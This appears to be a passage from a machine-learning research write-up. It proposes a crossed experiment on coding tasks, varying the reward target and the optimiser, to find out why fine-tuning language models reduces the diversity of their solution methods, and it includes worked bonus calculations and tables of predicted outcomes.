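Most of the tests that would cleanly separate the two explanations have been run only on toy policies. The large runs mainly vary training length or compare whole methods. They show that diversity falls, and sometimes that changing the training recipe helps, but they seldom compare the result with a predicted mix of outputs.

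### A crossed design for language models

Changing the target and the optimiser separately, in every combination, would settle more than any single test. Stahlberg and Byrne did something like this for translation. They ran three searches under two objectives, on the 48% of their sentences for which exact search was fast enough, and measured BLEU:

| Search | Log-probability | Log-probability divided by length |
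|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam of 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Better search made results much worse under the first objective but had no effect under the second. Someone who tested only beam search would have seen little reason to change the objective.

A version for diversity needs tasks with two methods that a program can tell apart, such as coding problems solvable with either a loop or recursion. Unit tests check the answers and a parser labels the method, so labelling takes little effort and is nearly free of error. About 200 training problems should be enough, if for each one the reference model uses each method in at least a tenth of its correct answers.

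The two targets should lie on either side of the reference model's mix, so that a run which barely learns cannot hit both. A bonus for correct answers that use method B sets the target:

bonus = β·( log of B's target odds − log of B's reference odds )

If a problem matches the running example, with B at 20% of the correct answers and β at 0.1, a bonus of +0.139 for B gives a target of 50 to 50, and a bonus of −0.251 gives 98 to 2 against B. Estimating the reference odds from 200 correct answers gives the even target an error of about four percentage points. These bonuses assume the textbook penalty. For code that implements the penalty differently, the bonuses have to be calculated from that code's fixed point.

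The first optimiser is the training recipe under investigation. The second could be supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's samples, with each answer weighted by exp(R/β). *GIST* (Huang et al.) shows that this fine-tuning fits the same target by minimising forward KL. Because it never samples from the changing policy, it avoids the feedback that drives a rich-get-richer collapse.

Five seeds for each of the four combinations make 20 runs. From each finished model, the researcher collects 64 correct answers per problem, or 12,800 in all. The main measures are the success rate and, for each problem, B's share and the effective number of methods. The unit of analysis is the run, because all the answers in a run come from the same weights. If B's average share has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across seeds, five runs give a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is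 easily small enough to tell 50% from 2%.

| What controls the outcome | Recipe, 50–50 target | Recipe, 98–2 target | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | B near 50% | B near 2% | Reaches both targets |
| Drift towards the common method | B well below 50% in every seed | B at 2% or less | Reaches both targets |
| Sampling noise | B near 0% or 100%, depending on the seed | B near 0% in most seeds | Reaches both targets |
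| Too little training | B still near 20% | B still near 20% | Reaches both targets |
| A limit on what the network can represent | Misses | May reach it | Misses the same target |
| An error in the predicted target | B settles at another value in every seed | B settles at another value in every seed | Reaches both targets |

Real results will probably fall between these rows, and log-odds make a mixed result easier to read. Moving the target from 50–50 to 98–2 should raise the log-odds of A over B by 3.9. Suppose the recipe leaves B at 30% under the first target and 1% under the second. The log-odds then differ by 3.7, so the change in target accounts for nearly all of the difference between the runs. But A's log-odds are also 0.7 to 0.8 above the target's in both runs, which means the optimiser roughly doubles the odds in favour of the common method under either target.
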